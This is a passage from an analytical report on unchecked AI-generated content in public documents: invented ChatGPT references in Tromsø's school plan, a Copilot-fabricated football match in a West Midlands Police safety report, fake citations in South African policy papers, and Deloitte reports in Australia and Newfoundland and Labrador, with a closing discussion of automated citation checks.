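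Accounts also differ on how much of the report ChatGPT wrote. Giske and colleagues write in one place that the municipality used it to generate the whole report, and in another that it generated part of it. Johnsen said that people had written the report with AI as an aid. It is hard to accept that ChatGPT generated the whole report, since it contains figures for individual schools and details of consultations with Sámi representatives. iTromsø also found that several pages were copied from older research without attribution.

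### Automation bias or a conclusion in need of sources

Using ChatGPT's references without looking them up was a commission error. It was also automation bias if the person who asked for them believed that ChatGPT had found real books. No published evidence shows what that person believed. It is more accurate to say that the group as a whole neglected to check, because at least one colleague had suspected the sources and the others did not follow up on the suspicion. The case also looks a lot like complacency, because overloaded people left a task half done.

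Another problem is that the working group had the text first and asked for sources afterwards, whereas researchers normally read studies before writing down what they found. Asking in that order invited references that agreed with the text and made a real study that disagreed unlikely to appear. The chapter's authors knew which conclusion the council preferred, and Barbara Vögele, a local Green politician, told iTromsø that the chapter seemed to have started from a conclusion.

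However, not all of the invented sources favour larger units. The research chapter cites five of the seven sources on PwC's list for the following claims.

| Invented source | Claim in the chapter |
|---|---|
| Nordahl and others (2018) | Stable, inclusive settings with qualified staff improve learning and well-being |
| Berg and Thorsen (2020) | Larger units can offer broader expertise, but distances may become a problem |
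| Haug (2014) | Putting nurseries and schools together can ease the move to school and save money |
| Jørgensen and Hansen (2019) | Merged centres have succeeded where the number of children is falling |
| NOVA, a research institute (2019) | Staff in small nurseries often have more time to adapt to each child |

The last claim is an argument against large nurseries. The same chapter also cautiously summarises older research on school size. It notes that one well-known Norwegian result came from a single lower secondary school and its feeder primary schools. It also cites an English review in which pupils at larger schools had better results but felt less attached to their school, and cautions that size may not be the cause of such differences. Officials determined to hide contrary evidence would probably have cut this summary.

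The passage with the invented sources is worded more confidently. It presents merged centres as an educational and financial success but gives no example that a reader could look up. Most likely, busy officials wanted references for claims they already found reasonable, and ChatGPT supplied some. This could have happened without any intent to deceive, but the invented sources made the case for mergers look stronger than the real research did.

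### Text that could describe any municipality

PwC concluded that the invented sources had not affected the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 to have fewer, larger schools. This argument is persuasive for the general direction but much weaker for the choice of eight particular schools, since the 2021 principles did not say which schools should close. PwC itself could not tell what had been decisive for the proposed structure. The project had spent much time on a matrix for comparing schools and then abandoned it, although the published report still described it.

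In September 2025, iTromsø reported that, according to the logs, somebody had asked ChatGPT which schools could be closed. This does not prove that officials followed the answer. Dated lists of candidate schools from before and after the conversation would be better evidence of whether they did. The council never voted on the proposal, so neither the invented sources nor ChatGPT's suggestions changed a final decision.

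The report's handling of the schools may be a more serious fault than its false references. Its repetition, smooth consultant's language and lack of local analysis had puzzled iTromsø's reporters before they knew about the false sources. They later found that important passages on research and on the best interests of children closely resembled what ChatGPT produces from a simple request.

Tromsø kommune had asked children for their views, and a clear majority of the primary pupils who commented on school size preferred small schools. The report responds with general arguments about staffing and full classes, and concludes that children will benefit from the changes in the longer run. Its assessment of children's interests names no individual schools. The assessment accepts that longer journeys will leave some pupils with less time for rest and play, but calls the distances acceptable without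 giving any. It also states that the changes will not harm the physical environment, then says a few paragraphs later that mergers will put pressure on buildings and outdoor areas.

The same report did include local information elsewhere. Vikran school, for example, had 18 pupils, space for 60 and the equivalent of 3.42 full-time staff. Before deciding whether to close a school like this, councillors need to know where the 18 children would go, how long the winter journey would take and how much the closure would save after paying for the bus. The claim that larger units offer broader expertise, even if true, does not give them any of this information.

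This kind of failure is harder to detect than a false source, because a librarian can search for a book and find that it does not exist. A wrong number is often easy to catch as well. The report lists Vikran's energy use in 2024 as 251,000 kWh, or 13,200 kWh per pupil, but dividing the total by 18 pupils gives about 13,900. (iTromsø reported 100 calculation errors in the school documents, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT caused them.) A general sentence about professional communities contains nothing to look up or recalculate. A reviewer could find every sentence in such a passage reasonable and still not notice what was left out.

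Software offers limited help in detecting AI-generated text. A commercial detector, ZeroGPT, found little in the report, although it flagged nine of the 18 references. iTromsø built its own detector by giving a language model an 800-word instruction, examples of AI-generated text and municipal documents from before 2020. Two AI experts endorsed the method, and the newspaper claimed only that passages resembled AI text. Giske and colleagues say that the logs later confirmed much of what the newspaper's detector had flagged, but do not give an error rate.

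A reviewer could check whether a paragraph is specific to Tromsø by replacing "Tromsø" with the name of another municipality. If the paragraph is still just as true, it cannot help anyone choose between schools in Tromsø. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not replace this check, because officials and consultants wrote vague policy prose long before ChatGPT existed.

The missing analysis probably matters more than the false references. If officials had replaced all seven invented sources with real ones, the report would have passed the university's check, but councillors would have had no better reason to close one school rather than another. The council had asked for a systematic analysis in 2021, and Norwegian law requires authorities to investigate a matter properly before deciding it. False references, which have also appeared in national policy papers, are at least a specific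 error that outsiders can object to.

### How the newspaper used its own AI tool

iTromsø had been using a language model on the same subject since the winter. Its reporters first obtained the records behind the municipality's plans, including condition reports on 36 school buildings, budgets, pupil forecasts and assessments of school routes. They loaded several thousand pages into Kotaemon, an open-source program for putting questions to a collection of documents. It worked by retrieval, with an extra step in which a more precise model ranked the passages again, and its answers came with references to the documents.

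The newspaper spent about two months building the tool and training its journalists to use it. For example, they asked it which buildings were in the worst condition, then visited schools to see for themselves. They also used budgets and pupil numbers to calculate the cost per pupil, and found that it was higher at rural schools than at those in the centre.

Both the newspaper and the municipality asked a model for text with references. But the newspaper started from documents it already had, so a reporter could open the cited page and compare it with the answer. The municipality's working group used a system that had no documents to link to, so checking each source meant a separate search. Linked references make checking quick enough that a busy person might do it. The person still has to read the source, because in the experiment with dermatology doctors, wrong answers were more persuasive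 when a source seemed to support them.

The evidence for the tool comes from the newspaper's own account, which it submitted to SKUP, a foundation for investigative journalism. The newspaper had an incentive to present its work well. Giske and colleagues do not report how often the system gave wrong answers. The newspaper also used an AI coding assistant to make a map of pupils' journeys, which needed careful checking too. The map suggested that some journeys could exceed the limit of 45 minutes for primary schools or 60 for lower secondary. The account names the service that turned addresses into map coordinates, but does not explain how the newspaper calculated travel times.

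### Since the withdrawal

The municipality has started again with outside help. In April 2026 it published a tender, *Knowledge basis nursery and school structure Tromsø municipality*, for a "comprehensive, knowledge-based and verifiable" evidence base. Bids were due on 1 June and had to remain valid for 151 days, until the end of October. The municipality does not appear to have announced a winner by early December.

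"Verifiable" is a sensible requirement after what happened, but the published notice does not define it. The selection criteria cover matters such as tax payments and environmental management, but not the use of AI or the checking of sources. The detailed tender documents may go further. If they do not, municipal staff will need to check the consultant's references and whether the analysis deals with actual schools. PwC had recommended a genuine review of both text and references before any future consultation, and an explanation of how the 2021 principles shaped the proposal.

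The budget crisis has meanwhile worsened. Statsforvalteren's *Innmelding i ROBEK* (2026), an August letter from the County Governor, reported Tromsø for entry in the state's register of municipalities in financial trouble. Its accumulated deficit had reached 292 million kroner, or 3.5% of operating revenue, above the 3% threshold. That figure comes from the 2025 accounts, and the municipality had not expected any savings from the school plan until 2026, so the plan's withdrawal did not cause the deficit.

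## Birmingham: a false football match in a police safety report

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had recommended keeping them out. A report explaining the force's reasons mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place, a false reference generated by Microsoft Copilot. Unlike the school plan that Tromsø withdrew before any vote, the Birmingham ban took effect. Some politicians and journalists soon linked the ban to AI. The West Ham match almost certainly did not cause it, although other material from Copilot may have contributed.

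### What the safety group decided

Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a council-run body that advises on the safety of public events, recommended excluding the supporters. The group cannot ban anyone itself. The council, which issues the stadium's safety certificate and can attach conditions to it, takes the group's advice, and the group relied heavily on the police. The Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Home Office, calls the police the main driver of the decision in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

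The home secretary also asked Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the police evidence. His report, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of meetings. He described the findings as preliminary.

The police first briefed the group orally on 7 October 2025. The silver commander, who ran the operation's tactics, described the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. Cooke found this briefing broadly accurate, apart from a colleague's mistake about the number of Palestinian flags burned. Two days later the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the supporters. The gold commander, who had overall charge, replied on 10 October with a letter that contained false statements about Amsterdam.

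On 16 October, other officers gave a second oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's errors. The group confirmed its advice that Maccabi supporters should get no tickets, and the chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day.

After the prime minister publicly called the decision wrong, the gold commander requested another meeting. The chair asked the police for a written report and promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander's report, dated 23 October, included the West Ham match. It went to the group on 24 October, and the ban stayed in place.

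The police had reason to expect trouble. In early September they received intelligence that some local people were being urged to arm themselves, and a visit by Legia Warsaw supporters in 2023 had ended in serious disorder and 50 arrests. Until 1 October, they still planned to host the Maccabi supporters. That day, a chief inspector held a video meeting with the Dutch commanders who had policed the Ajax match. Nobody recorded the meeting. Eight days later, the chief inspector turned his handwritten notes into an email, and he did not keep the notes. The two forces now disagree about what the Dutch commanders said.

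### How the match got into the report

The false match entered the planning almost seven weeks before the written report. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, eventually explained in a letter to MPs that the force's intelligence manager had used Copilot on 5 September to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK (Guildford, 2026). A football officer had also searched Google. The Copilot result reached the silver commander by email the same day and went into the commander's plan. The intelligence manager presented it to senior officers on 17 September, and five weeks later it appeared in the report for the SAG.

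The report dated the match to 9 November 2023, when West Ham actually played the Greek club Olympiacos. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, pointed this out to MPs at a hearing on 1 December, which the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records in full. The false match combined two real clubs with a real match day, much as invented references combine real authors with made-up titles.

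A phone call to the Metropolitan Police, who cover London, would have exposed the error. At the same hearing, Guildford said he believed nobody had called because the item was irrelevant. But a real match in London less than two years earlier would have been the best available guide to how these supporters behave in England, so anyone who believed it had happened had good reason to ask how it had gone.

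The national football policing system held no information about Maccabi playing in Britain, which was another warning that the match might not have happened. Guildford suggested at a second hearing on 6 January that this was because the teams had not played for so long (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). That does not fit a match supposedly played 22 months before the search. Another possible explanation is that officers file reports mainly when something notable happens, but then the lack of a report would have been mildly reassuring about the supporters.

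Cooke found two reasons why the force's intelligence checks missed the error. Some of the material in the report had not passed through the dedicated intelligence structure, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation did not help prepare the report. British police distinguish between information, which can come from anywhere, and intelligence, which somebody has assessed. The West Ham match was only information, but it appeared in a document that the SAG should have been able to rely on.

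Bypassing the intelligence structure cannot fully explain the error, because an intelligence manager had run the search and passed on the result. By late October the match had appeared in an email, a plan and a briefing, all based on the same Copilot answer. An officer who compared the report with the plan would have found that they agreed, but that agreement would not have verified the match.

### What the chief constable told MPs

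Guildford gave MPs two wrong explanations before giving the correct one. On 1 December he admitted that the West Ham match was false and said it came from "social media scraping". When an MP suggested the force had done an AI search, he replied, "No, not at all". He also said the error had made no material difference to the report.

On 6 January Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee, "We do not use AI", and said that an officer had found the match through Google. The chair asked whether this meant Google's AI function. Guildford answered that, as he understood it, the officer had just done a Google search. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, who had taken over as gold commander on 17 October, also told the MPs that the force had not used AI.

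Guildford had told inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January. On 12 January he sent MPs a correction. Radio Royal reported that he offered a "profound apology" in it and said that his earlier belief had been "honestly held".

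The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose. It also found that people inside the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by 6 January, so somebody should have told him before he gave evidence. MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out for himself.

His denials, like the report, relied on unchecked information. He repeated what colleagues had told him without looking at the search itself. The force could have found the source of the result in December by asking the person who first emailed it.

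### Whether AI caused the ban

Cooke's letter came out on 14 January 2026. That day, Dame Caroline Dinenage told the Commons that "the decision was partly made on the basis of a hallucinated AI report" (Parallel Parliament, *West Midlands Police Debate*, 2026). UnHerd (2026) argued that the invented match strengthened allegations that the police had fabricated their case.

The match was only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the written report.

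| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | No evidence for this; Dutch police told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 |
| Over 200 of the travelling supporters had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
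| 500 to 600 supporters targeted Muslim communities | Supporters targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
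| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke linked only the first of these to AI, and at least one of the others may have had a human origin. Guildford said the figure of 5,000 officers was the silver commander's "professional assumption", while Dutch police told inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. Lord Mann suspected that the police had reached their total for violent supporters by adding about 400 people stuck in a casino, with a hostile group outside, to the 50 to 70 near an altercation with taxi drivers. That would give at most 470, so it does not fully explain the figure.

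The dates are weaker evidence against blaming AI than they seem. The group made its decision on 16 October, a week before the written report existed, but the commanders had known about the supposed West Ham match since September.

How the police acted in September is better evidence, because for nearly four weeks after the Copilot search they kept planning for Maccabi supporters to attend. O'Hara made this point to MPs who suspected that the force had looked for reasons to justify a ban. Chief Constable Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, reviewed the operation and concluded that the meeting with the Dutch commanders was the "tipping point". The passage about West Ham that Lord Mann read out to MPs mentioned no violence at the match, so it is very hard to see how the match could have persuaded anyone to exclude the supporters.

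The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. According to the committee, AI-derived material was already in the letter of 10 October, six days before the group's decision. The letter stated that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was "targeted towards Muslim communities".

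The committee does not say which of the letter's claims came from Copilot, or when someone ran the query. Guildford had told MPs that the chief inspector heard much of this from the Dutch commanders. The same claims may have come from both sources, or officers may have confused the two. Without the handwritten notes, it may be impossible to find out.

Cooke found that the officers who spoke on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but he thought the gold and silver commanders would have had them in mind when deciding what to recommend. AI output may therefore have influenced the original recommendation, but the published evidence does not show that it did. The recording of the meeting shows that the group considered a range of factors, not just how Maccabi supporters had behaved.

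If the group really did start afresh at its meeting on 24 October, it had a chance to lift the ban, and an accurate report might have led members to press the police on alternatives. For example, Lord Mann had proposed bringing supporters from London in coaches under police escort. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the watchdog that investigates serious complaints against the police, states that the report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans" (IOPC, 2026).

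The decision of 16 October came before the report, so it cannot have been based on it. But the report as a whole probably did help to keep the ban in place after 24 October, because the chair had asked for material "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The sentence about West Ham could have been deleted without affecting the report's argument for a ban, but correcting the seven statements about Amsterdam would have seriously weakened that argument.

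### Why the errors passed

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced both how the police reached their recommendation and how strongly they presented it. The Home Affairs Committee agreed. After 1 October the force believed that Maccabi supporters were unusually dangerous to local residents, and it did little to test that belief. It did not speak to police in other countries where the club had played more recently. Before recommending the ban, it also did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community, some of whom might have challenged its view. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

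The claim about the river is the clearest example of this bias. The police already had official Dutch reports that described a Maccabi supporter as the victim, yet they wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown people into the river.

All seven errors about Amsterdam also made the disorder or the supporters look worse. If each had been equally likely to exaggerate or to understate, the chance of all seven exaggerating would be 1 in 128. The errors were not independent, and Cooke listed only some of the inaccuracies, so this figure overstates how unlikely the pattern was. But carelessness alone would normally produce a few errors in the supporters' favour.

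Readers have little reason to question a false detail that fits what they already believe. An officer who expected Maccabi supporters to attack residents would find the river story plausible and read on. The same officer would have been more likely to ask for the source if the report had said that residents attacked a supporter. Dutch police showed the same tendency in the predictive policing experiment.

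A language model makes this problem worse because it can produce a specific, plausible detail within seconds, before anyone has done the reading that might have changed their mind. Whether anyone then catches the model's error depends on what the reader already believes. If some of the Amsterdam claims did come from Copilot, this is probably why they stayed in the report.

The West Ham match does not fit this pattern as well. It entered the planning while the police still expected to host the supporters, and it did not make them look dangerous. It probably survived because it seemed a minor background fact that nobody had reason to dispute. Whoever accepted Copilot's answer without checking it made a commission error, and perhaps showed automation bias. The use of Copilot was apparently unauthorised, and nobody told the chief constable about it at first, so the officers who later repeated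 the claim may have been trusting a colleague without knowing that AI was involved.

The false match may still have done some harm by making the question of how Maccabi supporters behave in Britain look settled. Police could have asked about the club's matches at Chelsea, where Lord Mann recalled about 3,000 travelling supporters, and at Stoke. He also told MPs that the club had played 103 away matches in European competitions, and that he had found only one fine for violence in 25 years, for an incident in Hungary in 2013. The report lacked this kind of contrary evidence, although these facts do not prove that the Birmingham match would have been safe.

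The SAG could have caught the errors about Amsterdam, since the events were on public record. The Home Affairs Committee found that the SAG did not challenge the police enough. It had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, which gave the police a chance to harden their case. Tromsø's officials had likewise written their text before they asked for sources. In Birmingham the evidence became less accurate with each written request. The first oral briefing was nearly accurate, the letter contained several false claims, and the final report repeated them and added more.

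### Consequences for the force and the safety group

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford. In the statement, which Westminster Brief reproduces, she spoke of a "failure of leadership". Guildford retired later that month and received £57,800, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

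Scott Green, the acting chief constable, suspended the use of Copilot "until further notice" and promised "bespoke training" across the force, according to The JC. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported that the suspension was still in place in early March.

Suspending Copilot removes one source of false statements, but may have a limited effect if staff were already using it without permission. It also would not have prevented the mistake about 5,000 officers, if that was the silver commander's own estimate. Requiring a source beside every factual claim in a SAG report would help more. A reader who saw "Copilot search, 5 September" beside the West Ham match would have known to look it up, and one who saw "commander's estimate" beside the 5,000 officers would not have mistaken it for a Dutch figure.

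The Home Affairs Committee directed most of its recommendations at the wider system. It asked the Cabinet Office, which was already reviewing the guidance for SAGs, to consider how much challenge they should be able to provide. It also wanted a way to escalate decisions with national consequences, a special category for nationally significant football matches, and a ban on elected politicians sitting on SAGs. One councillor in the Birmingham group had promoted a petition to cancel the match and did not declare this at the first meeting. The committee could not establish whether politics had influenced the decision. In Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), the council leader accepted that there were "clear actions for the council" but stressed that the police had been the key drivers.

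The government accepted only some of this in its reply, which the Home Affairs Committee published on 29 April 2026. It promised new guidance to help SAGs challenge the evidence they receive. It declined to introduce an escalation process for now and left councils to decide who sits on the groups, although it agreed members should have relevant expertise. Departments were working on options for nationally significant events but wanted to see the results of the police inspectorate's wider inspection first. New guidance could help, but SAG members will still need time to read the sources behind a police report, and somebody will need to be willing to question a senior officer.

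The question of individual blame remains open. The IOPC began an independent investigation in January and announced on 26 August that it had notified five people that their conduct was under investigation. It believes there is an indication that three of them may have committed gross misconduct. Guildford may have failed to ensure that the report received enough scrutiny. A senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. A staff member who researched intelligence for the match allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings.

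The IOPC is investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct, over their oversight of the operation or the report and an alleged lack of balance towards the supporters. It stresses that serving notices does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. At the time of the August announcement, it had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

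## South Africa and Deloitte: invented sources in policy papers and paid reports

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found invented sources in two South African policy papers and in two reports that governments had bought from Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms. South Africa withdrew one of the policy papers entirely. In the other three cases, officials or consultants accepted that references were false but stood by the recommendations.

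### The AI policy that South Africa withdrew

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies spent months drafting a national AI policy that proposed a regulator, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund, among other bodies. Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by the government news agency SAnews. The department published the draft on 10 April and gave the public two months to respond.

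On 25 April the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 sources were fictitious. The invented articles were attributed to real journals. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* reports that editors at three of these journals told News24 they had never published the articles. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day. In his statement, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reproduces in full, he called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" and promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

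Officials gave a fuller account to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that two officials had admitted to editing the draft with ChatGPT without telling anyone. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, traced the false references to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish and used as background. But when the committee's chair asked whether the references in the policy had actually come from that document, she would not confirm it.

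The Chilean explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because one of the journals that denied publishing a cited article was the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, which a Chilean policy document would be unlikely to cite. ChatGPT may have added references while officials were editing, or the Chilean document may already have contained some invented ones. Dated drafts would show whether the references came in with the translated material or appeared after the editing.

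Malatsi told MPs that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", according to ITWeb. He blamed officials for not disclosing that they had used AI, and the department for having no system to check references. The lack of a system seems more important, because a disclosure rule depends on the honesty of the people whose work needs checking. Checking every reference would have taken one person about 11 hours, at ten minutes each. A random sample of ten would have had a 64% chance of including at least one of the six invented ones.

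The department suspended the two officials as a precaution. MPs worried that they were scapegoats, because the draft had also passed through internal review, the minister's office and Cabinet. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". ITWeb reported that the investigation was still under way in mid-June, when the formal withdrawal appeared in the Government Gazette. Malatsi stayed in office and appointed seven unpaid experts to review the next draft, including its evidence and references, while the department's own staff write it.

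The department originally planned to publish the new draft in January 2027. By September, Malatsi was promising only to put it before Cabinet by the end of March, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). In late November the officials rewriting it told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, according to *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026). The false references have therefore delayed the policy by about a year. Correcting the list and extending the comment period would have taken much less time, although nobody had publicly confirmed that the other 61 sources were sound. Fasken, a law firm, expected the policy's direction to stay much the same anyway, because the draft followed a 2024 government framework that is still in place.

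### The immigration paper that kept its text

News24 then checked a second document that Cabinet had approved, a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees from the Department of Home Affairs. It found that 102 of the 148 references were fake, allAfrica reports. Anyone who looked up three references at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one fake.

On 30 April, Home Affairs suspended a chief director and said it would suspend a director who had helped with the drafting. It also hired two law firms, one to run the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out.

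Home Affairs withdrew the reference list but not the white paper. In a statement quoted by Moyo (2026) in *Home Affairs officials suspended over AI ‘hallucinations’*, the department said that somebody seemed to have generated the list and attached it afterwards, because the text does not cite the references. By that account, the false sources had not materially affected the reforms, which include a points system for citizenship and limits on asylum claims by people who have already passed through a safe country.

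One department abandoned a policy because at least 9% of its sources were fictitious, while Home Affairs kept a policy after journalists found that 69% of its references were. Home Affairs can reasonably argue that the fake references did not affect its policy, since a list added to a finished text cannot have shaped it. But if the text cites nothing on the list, the 46 references that News24 did not call fake did not support the reforms either, and readers cannot trace the research behind any of the reforms.

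### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found in the report.

The enquiry is the first item in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, a set of emails and letters about the report. Deloitte had cited two works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, and Crawford confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about modular system design. According to the enquiry, Carney's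 article argued against placing excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025) wrote in Fortune that the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. On 2 September, Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. In a letter, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, objected that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations without telling DEWR that AI was the cause. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

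Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September. It had amended footnotes and the reference list, rewritten the summary of the court case and edited the wording elsewhere. It had also added a disclosure about AI. In its covering letter, Deloitte said this disclosure recorded the agreed use of AI on computer code, but did not mention disclosing the use that probably caused the false citations.

Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000. The government's procurement records put the original contract at about A$440,000, so Deloitte returned about 22% of the fee. Press reports have confused the refund with the contract price. The US$290,000 that appears in many articles is the approximate price of the whole contract in American dollars, as Paoli correctly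 reports. Region reported that the Greens wanted Deloitte to repay everything.

### Deloitte's staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador is short of nurses and doctors. In March 2023 it hired Deloitte to write a plan for its health workforce. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023) put the price at C$1.1 million, but the final cost was nearly C$1.6 million. The province published the 526-page plan in May 2025, and six months later a local news outlet found at least four citations to papers that did not exist or appeared not to.

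The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* describes the claims that the false papers were cited to support. The plan cited one for the claim that incentives to recruit and keep staff cost less than recruiting and training new employees. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor whom the plan named as a co-author, said that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. The plan cited another for the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, one of its supposed authors, said that the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named.

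A third false citation supported the uncontroversial claim that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress. Its link worked but led to an article on a different subject on the cited journal's website.

Deloitte Canada answered four days after the story appeared. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, an unnamed spokesperson says the firm had not used AI to write the plan, only "to support a small number of research citations", and that it "firmly stands behind" the recommendations. Deloitte promised to correct the citations but did not answer questions about a refund, and the later coverage does not mention one.

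A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it could not investigate. The province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that the regulator does not register, rather than with the accounting firm Deloitte LLP. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) also describes emails in which government staff cleared a draft press reply with Deloitte. The health department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the firm's review. The province has since changed its purchasing rules to require bidders to declare any use of AI, and a minister quoted by Brake said the government may audit that use.

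### How the error rates compare

Published counts of both false and total references exist for only some of these documents. Reports on online threats from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also contained AI-generated or otherwise wrong references. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* gives a count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 for one report.

| Document | Problem references | Share | What the count covers |
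|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA threat report | 26 of 492 | 5% | Incorrect footnotes |
| South African AI policy | At least 6 of 67 | At least 9% | Sources that do not exist |
| South African immigration paper | 102 of 148 | 69% | Fake references |

The ENISA figure may include faults less serious than invention, since the agency's revised version corrected some links. The figure for the AI policy is a minimum. At least seven of the 18 sources in Tromsø's list were invented, a share between those of the two South African papers. The Newfoundland and Labrador plan has at least four invented sources, but an error rate can't be calculated because no total has been published.

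Somebody also had reason to check these documents, so they cannot show how common the problem is across government. The nearest broad figure is for academic papers. The Next Web cites an analysis in *Nature* which found that 2.6% of papers published in 2025 had at least one potentially hallucinated citation, up from 0.3% in 2024. That figure counts a paper with one such citation the same as a paper with a hundred.

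### What an automated check can and cannot catch

Britain's Upper Tribunal described a new claim form in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, after lawyers filed documents with false cases. The form requires a legal representative to confirm that each authority cited exists, that the citation will lead a reader to it, and that it supports the point of law. Software is good at checking the first of these, fairly good at the second and poor at the third.

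A program can look up each title, author and identifier in a library index within seconds, and would probably have flagged Crawford's two books and all six fictitious sources in the AI policy. It can also test links, but that would not have flagged the respiratory therapy citation in Newfoundland, because the link worked. To catch that error, the program would have had to compare the title on the linked page with the title in the reference.

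Programs also raise false alarms, particularly in government work, where many sources are council reports, old books or foreign documents that no index covers. In Tromsø, some of the sources that journalists could not trace may have been real. Suppose a checker run on South Africa's AI policy flagged all six fictitious sources, but also a tenth of the 61 others because it could not find them. It would flag about 12 references, half of them false alarms. A busy official who checked the first three and found that all were real might well ignore the rest.

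It is harder to test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, because somebody has to read both. For example, a checker would probably have flagged the reference to Carney's article because the title did not match. An editor could then have put in the correct title, and the reference would have passed every later check while still pointing to an article that, by the academic's account, argued something else. In its letter, Deloitte said that it had corrected the citations, but not whether anyone had reread the sources.

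There is less evidence on whether cited sources support the text, and it comes mainly from tests of AI systems rather than from published policy papers. When the models tested by Rao and colleagues used a link checker, fewer than 1% of their links were dead. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* found unsupported content in up to about a fifth of the GPT-5 system's answers. The first rate is per link and the second per answer, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that once a checker has removed missing sources, most of the remaining risk is in real sources that do not support the text. The two South African counts do not cover this kind of error, so the true share of bad references in both papers could be higher than the table shows.

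A second language model can compare a claim with the text of its source, which is useful for deciding what a person should read first. But it needs the full text, which is often behind a paywall, and it can make the same mistakes as the first model. For the few claims that a recommendation depends on, there is no good substitute for a person checking the source.

### Whether the recommendations can stand

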